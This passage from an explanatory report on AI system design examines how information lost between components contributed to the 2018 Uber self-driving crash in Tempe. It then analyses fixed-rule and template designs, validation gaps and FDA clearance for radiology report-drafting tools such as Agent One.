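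But keeping the tracking history might not have been enough. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software consistently classified Herzberg as a bicycle while she moved about six feet sideways. It had a usable history for most of that time but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The assumption that bicycles follow their lane apparently outweighed her actual movement.

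Uber later changed both rules, so the software kept an object's history after a change of class and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes a simulation in which Uber ran a later version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. This version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the classification had also changed, the simulation can't show how much the retained history contributed.

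Other companies' systems also reclassify road users while tracking them. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that this happened to 2.1% of the road users in a large dataset from Lyft's self-driving cars. Taking the most common class over half a second corrected only 1–3% of these cases.

The team gave the prediction module the probability of every class, whereas a typical system passes on only the most likely class. On data from Tokyo, where the classes were often uncertain, this reduced the average error of three-second forecasts from 0.69 to 0.65 metres. On the Lyft data it made almost no difference, because Lyft's perception software nearly always gave one class a very high probability, even for objects whose class kept changing. Passing on probabilities therefore helps only if they reflect how uncertain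 the classification is.

### One second without braking

When the software recognised the emergency, preventing the collision would have required braking harder than its limit of 0.71 g. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such situations because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During this second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator was supposed to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

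After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have softened the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay probably did less harm than the late recognition. The software also limited how quickly braking force could build up. With that limit, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let braking force build up four times as quickly, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

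### The disabled factory braking system

The car, a Volvo XC90, came with its own narrow tool, a system that detected pedestrians and could apply the brakes without waiting for a planner. Uber's software switched it off in self-driving mode because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gave similar results. When driven at a moving dummy with a bicycle, the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

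Uber later moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so both companies' systems could run together. The systems did conflict, but Uber could have solved this before the crash.

### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

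The investigators described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. The readers who searched mammograms less thoroughly when they had an AI tool may have made a similar mistake.

Uber's management had made such lapses more likely. About five months before the crash, the company cut the operators in each car from two to one. It recorded the operators on camera but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though its reviews had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that field.

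According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The Board also named several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, all of which the Board attributed to a poor safety culture
- Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
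- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The Board did not mention the lost tracking history in this statement. It found separately that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known limitations, including the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Uber knew about the hazard, since it trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software assigned no goal to such people.

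The handover was therefore one of several failures. An attentive operator, the factory braking system or better prediction would each probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The Board asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. Another developer later acquired the self-driving division, and the Board closed the recommendation in April 2024, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

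### What the logs established

Uber's system recorded each object's class and predicted path, as well as the car's plan. Investigators could establish from these records that the sensors had detected Herzberg in time and that the failure came later, in classification and prediction. Video alone could not have shown this. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, which could suggest that the system had no chance to react.

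Investigators also used the logs to check the operator's account. She said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction for the previous 19 minutes. Records from the video service showed that her phone had been streaming throughout the trip.

Investigators could partly check Uber's data against Volvo's recorders. The two sources agreed on the car's movements, but Volvo's system did not record how Uber's software classified Herzberg, so for that investigators depended on data and a playback that Uber supplied. A communication delay in the logs also made it unclear whether the car began its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

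These logs recorded the intermediate results that the software used, so they are better evidence than an AI agent's stated reasons, which can omit what changed its answer. But investigators also had to know the rule about tracking history, because without it "bicycle, stationary" would look like an ordinary prediction. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. If reclassifying an object had erased its tracking history on any of those trips, the logs could have revealed the problem to someone looking for it.

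### How far the comparison goes

The planner in Uber's car was not a general model, so the crash can't show how a general model would have handled the same information. A general model that received the whole sequence of classes and positions might have concluded that someone was walking a bicycle across the road. If it had received only the latest class and position, it would have lacked the same information that Uber's planner lacked, and might have filled the gap with a plausible guess.

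*Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a driving system that does include a general model, but it has so far run only in simulation. A fixed planner prepares several possible paths and removes the unsafe ones, and a vision-language model trained to drive chooses from the rest. If the model outputs a different action, such as sudden acceleration, a separate check is supposed to veto it unless the planner's calculations support it.

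In 36 simulated drives, the veto never triggered. The code that interpreted the model's output had converted every request into an approved option before the veto checked it. This did not create an unsafe path, but it removed the information the veto needed to work. As in Tempe, information was lost in the conversion between two components.

The simulator supplied the true position and type of every object, so the drives did not test how well the model works when an object's classification keeps changing. Running on a consumer graphics card, the model took between 8.4 and 24 seconds to answer, longer than the time between the detection of Herzberg and the crash.

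Some lessons from Tempe concern only the handover, so they apply to any kind of planner. One is that a system should keep an object's earlier measurements when its label changes. For example, a hospital system might link a patient's scans by the name of each finding. If a detector calls the same spot a "nodule" one year and an "opacity" the next, the general model would receive what looks like a new finding, with no sign that it had grown from 5 to 8 mm. The system should instead link the two by their location in the lung and pass on both measurements, along with the change of name.

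A component should also not treat "unknown" as "harmless". Uber's software did this when it assumed that unclassified objects were standing still. Developers can test for both errors before anyone is at risk by changing an object's label partway through a test while keeping its true position and movement the same. Testing the detector and the planner separately would miss these errors, because the detector's positions can be accurate and the planner can respond correctly to the path it receives.

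## Fixed rules around the general model: the Agent One imaging platform

Developers can prevent some handover errors by having ordinary code, instead of a general model, decide what happens to a tool's result. In *Agent One Technical Report*, Farez (2026) describes a radiology platform that works largely this way. Agent One stores and displays scans, and has three AI modules, for chest X-rays, brain MRI and screening mammograms. In each module, deep learning models analyse the images, then a second stage drafts a report. A physician must review, edit and sign every draft.

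### Templates for X-rays and brain scans

In the X-ray and brain modules, a program builds the report from fixed templates. For example, if the X-ray tool returned "pleural effusion, left, present", the program might insert the sentence "There is fluid around the left lung." For a brain scan, it might insert the measured volume of a structure next to the normal range for the patient's age.

A correct template program cannot add a finding that no tool returned or omit one that a tool did return. In the accuracy formula, this means r = 1, k = 1 and c = 0, so the report is exactly as accurate as the tool.

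Testers can also check such a program completely. If it handles 14 findings, each either present or absent, a computer can generate and check all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible reports. This part of the system could be verified in the strict sense, but the detectors that supply the findings could not.

A template can still mislead the reader. If the tool gives a probability of 0.52 against a threshold of 0.5, a flat statement that there is fluid hides the uncertainty, much as GPT-4's advice did in the oncology study. A closing line such as "no other abnormality" would also rule out diseases that none of the tools tests for. However, a developer who notices such a fault can correct the template once for all later reports.

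### Three mammograms

In the mammography module, a general vision-language model describes each examination, and fixed rules determine whether the platform uses the description. The platform drafts a report only if the examination is classed as negative or benign. Otherwise, the radiologist receives a fixed text that leaves the interpretation to them.

On the BI-RADS scale, "negative" and "benign" are categories 1 and 2. *MammoClaw* (2026), which describes a different mammography agent, gives the full definitions. Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images, and category 3 means "probably benign", with a chance of cancer below 2%. Categories 4 and 5 are suspicious and highly suspicious, and category 6 is cancer already confirmed by biopsy. If Agent One's rules follow this scale, even a "probably benign" finding gets the fixed text.

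The table follows three invented examinations through the rules.

| Step | Healthy breast | Visible cancer | Overlooked cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the images show | Nothing abnormal | An irregular mass on the left | A faint distortion on the right |
| Class | Negative | Suspicious | Negative |
| Model's description | "No suspicious findings" | An account of the mass, right or wrong | "No suspicious findings" |
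| What the rules do | Use the description | Discard the description | Use the description |
| What the radiologist receives | A normal draft report | The fixed text | A normal draft report |

For the visible cancer, the rules prevent the model from putting the mass in the wrong breast or calling it a harmless cyst. They also discard a correct description, so the radiologist gets no help with the report that takes the most work. Anyone who knows the rules can still infer from the fixed text that the examination was not classed as negative or benign, but the text doesn't give a location.

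In the case of the overlooked cancer, the rules work as intended, but the woman still gets a normal draft. A tester could prove that no examination outside the two permitted classes ever receives a draft. That would not prove that no cancer ever receives one, because that depends on whether the examinations are classified correctly.

### How often a draft could hide a cancer

Published results for a mammography tool called Entelai Mammo give a rough idea of how accurate such a tool can be, but they do not measure the accuracy of Agent One's rules. *Assessment and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Breast Cancer Detection* reports a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 64% on 155 cases from Argentina. Only 19 of these were cancers, so the sensitivity is uncertain. On 14,666 Swedish cases, 94 of them cancers, the tool had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87. That figure summarises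 performance across all possible thresholds, so it does not show how accurate the tool would be at the single threshold a rule about drafts has to use.

Suppose a module with the Argentine error rates screened 1,000 women, five of whom had cancer. On average, about 637 healthy women and 0.5 women with cancer would get a draft, so roughly one draft in 1,275 would be for a woman with cancer. The other 4.5 women with cancer would get the fixed text, along with about 358 healthy women. A stricter threshold would let fewer cancers through but also produce fewer drafts.

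The radiologist may still notice the overlooked cancer, but a draft reporting no suspicious findings could make that less likely. In the Nottingham experiment on mammography, readers' median sensitivity on cancers that the AI tool had missed fell by 32 percentage points when they used the tool. If a draft had the same effect, radiologists would miss about 0.16 more cancers per 1,000 women screened (0.5 × 0.32), or about one per 6,000. A written statement might influence them more or less than a missing mark does. Researchers could test this by showing radiologists cancers that the module had classed as negative, with the draft, with the fixed text and with neither.

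*MammoSeek* (2026) describes a system that uses its general model's text in the opposite cases. An agent examines the mammogram, enlarges selected areas and assigns a BI-RADS category. A separate decision layer, calibrated on patients' later outcomes, combines that category with scores from image models to decide whether to recall the woman. If it recalls her, the report includes the agent's findings.

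False text is likely to do less harm in *MammoSeek*'s reports of recalled breasts, because these women will have further tests that should expose an invented finding, whereas a woman with a false normal report may have none until her next screening. Agent One's rules do avoid a different danger, text that makes a suspicious finding sound harmless. But they allow the vision-language model to write only the most routine reports, most of which a template could probably produce.

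Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that a European certificate from September 2026 allows software from the company Vara to report normal breast screenings without direct review by a radiologist. Without that review, a false normal report would be more dangerous because nobody would read the images of the missed cancer.

### What the validation studies tested

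Agent One's validation studies mostly tested the tools and not the text. The table lists them by module.

| Module | Study | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Cancer and breast-density results in five groups of patients | Tool alone |
| Chest X-ray | Comparison with three radiologists on 200 examinations from CheXpert, a public collection | Tool alone |
| Chest X-ray | COVID-19 pneumonia study with several readers | Probably readers with the tool |
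| Brain MRI | Agreement of measured volumes, robustness to different scanners, outlines of lesions, and how common shrinkage of the brain is | Tool alone |
| Brain MRI | Effect on clinical decisions | Doctors with the module's results |

The five mammography groups differed in country, equipment, share of women with cancer and reference standard. This variety is useful because a tool's error rates can change with any of these. It also makes the five results hard to compare, because some were checked against biopsies and others against radiologists' opinions.

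For the X-ray and brain modules, testing the tool nearly amounts to testing the drafted report, because a correct template adds no errors. This isn't true for mammography, where a vision-language model writes the description. The report's abstract mentions no test of those descriptions. A draft could put a harmless cyst in the wrong breast even when the examination is correctly classed as benign, and a test of the cancer result would not count that as an error.

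The study of clinical decisions comes closest to testing the whole chain because it includes the doctor. But it concerns brain scans, so it provides little evidence about whether radiologists would catch a mistake in a mammography draft.

### Checking positions with geometry

Fixed rules can also answer questions about an image. *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification* (Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the relative position of two organs on a CT slice. Vision-language models do badly at this task. On 938 true-or-false questions, Qwen2-VL answered 51.6% correctly and MedGemma 51.8%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

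The system takes a question such as "Is the liver left of the spleen?" and handles it in four steps:

1. A small parser turns the question into "liver, left of, spleen". If it fails, a vision-language model takes over.
2. A program matches both names to the 61 structures that the detector covers, and rejects the question if it finds no match.
3. The detector draws a box around each organ.
4. A program compares the centres of the two boxes.

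If the liver's centre were 180 pixels from the left edge of the image and the spleen's were 400, the answer would be "true". No general model makes this final decision, and the system stores the result of every step.

| General model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in the system |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 51.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.6% | 94.1% |

The rise of about 40 points is partly due to training. The team trained the detector on other patients from the same benchmark and on two other collections, while the general models had no such training. Training Qwen2-VL on the benchmark's questions would have made the comparison fairer. MedGemma's F1 score of 67.2% also suggests that, alone, it answered "true" to nearly every question, so its 51.8% hardly measures perception.

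Because the system stores each step, Abel and colleagues could trace all 55 errors of the better version to their sources.

| Source of the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| The detector placed an organ's centre inaccurately | 28 |
| The system misread the question | 15 |
| The detector missed an organ | 12 |
| The geometric comparison | 0 |

The detector caused 40 of the 55 errors, so a better detector would help most. The choice of general model also mattered, even in this minor role. With MedGemma as the general model, the system made about 79 errors. The detector and the geometry were the same, so the extra 24 or so probably came from misreading the questions.

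The 12 missed organs point to a design weakness. Every question received a "true" or "false" answer, so the system apparently answered even when the detector had not found one of the organs. About half of such answers would be right by luck, so the detector may also have missed organs in cases that the error count does not include. Returning "organ not found" would have been safer, although it would have scored no better on this test, which counted invalid answers as wrong.

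A fixed rule also depends on how its terms are defined. The system compares positions in the image, but radiologists normally view a CT slice as if from the patient's feet, so the patient's right side appears on the left. The liver, which is on the right side of the body, therefore appears to the left of the spleen. A developer who copied "left" from this system into a report would name the wrong side every time, though one line of code would correct it.

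The system handles only pairs of structures on single slices. It cannot determine distance or overlap, or whether one structure lies inside another. A radiologist who wants to know whether a tumour touches a blood vessel would still need another tool.

### What fixed rules gain and lose

Fixed rules mainly make the system more predictable. A fixed program runs the same steps every time, while an orchestrator that chooses its own steps may skip a tool, call one that doesn't exist or reject a correct result.

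Rules in a prompt are weaker than rules in code, because the model may not follow the prompt. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) includes a German prompt that forbids its agents from making medical judgements or signing off reports. Code could enforce the ban on signing by giving the agent no way to sign. Another instruction tells the agent to preserve the certainty of its source, so that a finding the source "cannot rule out with certainty" does not become "confirmed". Code can't easily enforce this instruction, because it would have to recognise the same meaning in different words.

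The main loss is coverage, because a template can report only the findings its designers planned for. It cannot explain those findings in light of the patient's history. It also cannot flag a tool's result as suspicious, as GPT-4 did when a slide classifier contradicted Ms Xing's laboratory report, unless someone has written a rule for that contradiction.

How much this loss matters depends on the work. Most screening mammograms are normal, so a system that drafts only normal reports can still save a lot of typing. In a cancer clinic, where most scans show disease and doctors want to know what has changed, the same rules would rarely produce a draft. Developers can also combine the two approaches, for example by fixing the sequence of tool calls that RadAgent learned in training.

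### Who validates the combination

A single developer makes Agent One and can test its tools, rules and text together. Other products separate these responsibilities. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes software that takes findings from whichever AI models a radiology practice selects and puts them into each radiologist's own report templates. HOPPR says Presto works with any vision-language model (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

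This flexibility makes validation harder. With five detectors, four vision-language models and three sets of templates, there are 60 possible combinations. Each detector's maker can test its own detector, and HOPPR can test its software with some of the models, but the practice may be the first to use its combination. The practice may also be the only party that knows when a component changes.

US regulation depends on a device's intended use, the purpose the manufacturer declares for it. The device's labelling also states who should use it and on which patients. Most AI products for radiology reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use, and a major change in that use requires a new submission.

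Suppose the FDA has cleared a nodule detector to help radiologists find nodules on chest CT scans. If a general model instead receives the detector's marks and writes a report, both the user and the output have changed. The detector's clearance does not show that the model interprets the marks correctly, or that a radiologist will notice when it doesn't. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device.

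The intended use can matter more than the technology. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that the FDA cleared software from DeepHealth in September. The company derived it from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. But the software is in effect a narrow tool, meant to help detect and locate abnormalities such as nodules and collapsed lungs. Clearance for that purpose would not cover a later version that wrote the whole report.

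A company that sells a detector and a general model as one reporting product is the natural party to test the combination. Responsibility is less clear when a hospital connects products from several companies itself. At a minimum, the hospital would need to test the complete system on its own past cases, including some where a tool failed or returned a false result, and repeat the test whenever a component changed.

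### Designation is not clearance

In 2026 the FDA gave Breakthrough Device Designation to at least two products that draft radiology reports. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. In November, Harrison.ai announced a designation for software that also uses earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports. These inputs are meant to give the software the coverage that templates lack.

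An FDA Breakthrough Device Designation gives a manufacturer more contact with the agency during development and priority review. It doesn't permit the company to sell the device, and the FDA grants it before judging whether the device is safe and effective. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's own announcement, states that the software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared or approved it. It adds that only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorization. Many of the others may still be in development, so they can't all be counted as failures.

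The announcement also gives two early results. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in 49% less time. In the company's internal tests on 14 types of finding, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

The second result resembles the early evidence for the first mammography software, which did not help radiologists find more cancers in ordinary practice. A draft helps only if the radiologist accepts its correct additions and rejects its false ones, and the 63% measures neither. The time saved is also ambiguous, since radiologists could finish sooner by typing less or by searching the images less carefully. A study that recorded missed and false findings in the signed reports, with and without drafts, could distinguish between these explanations.
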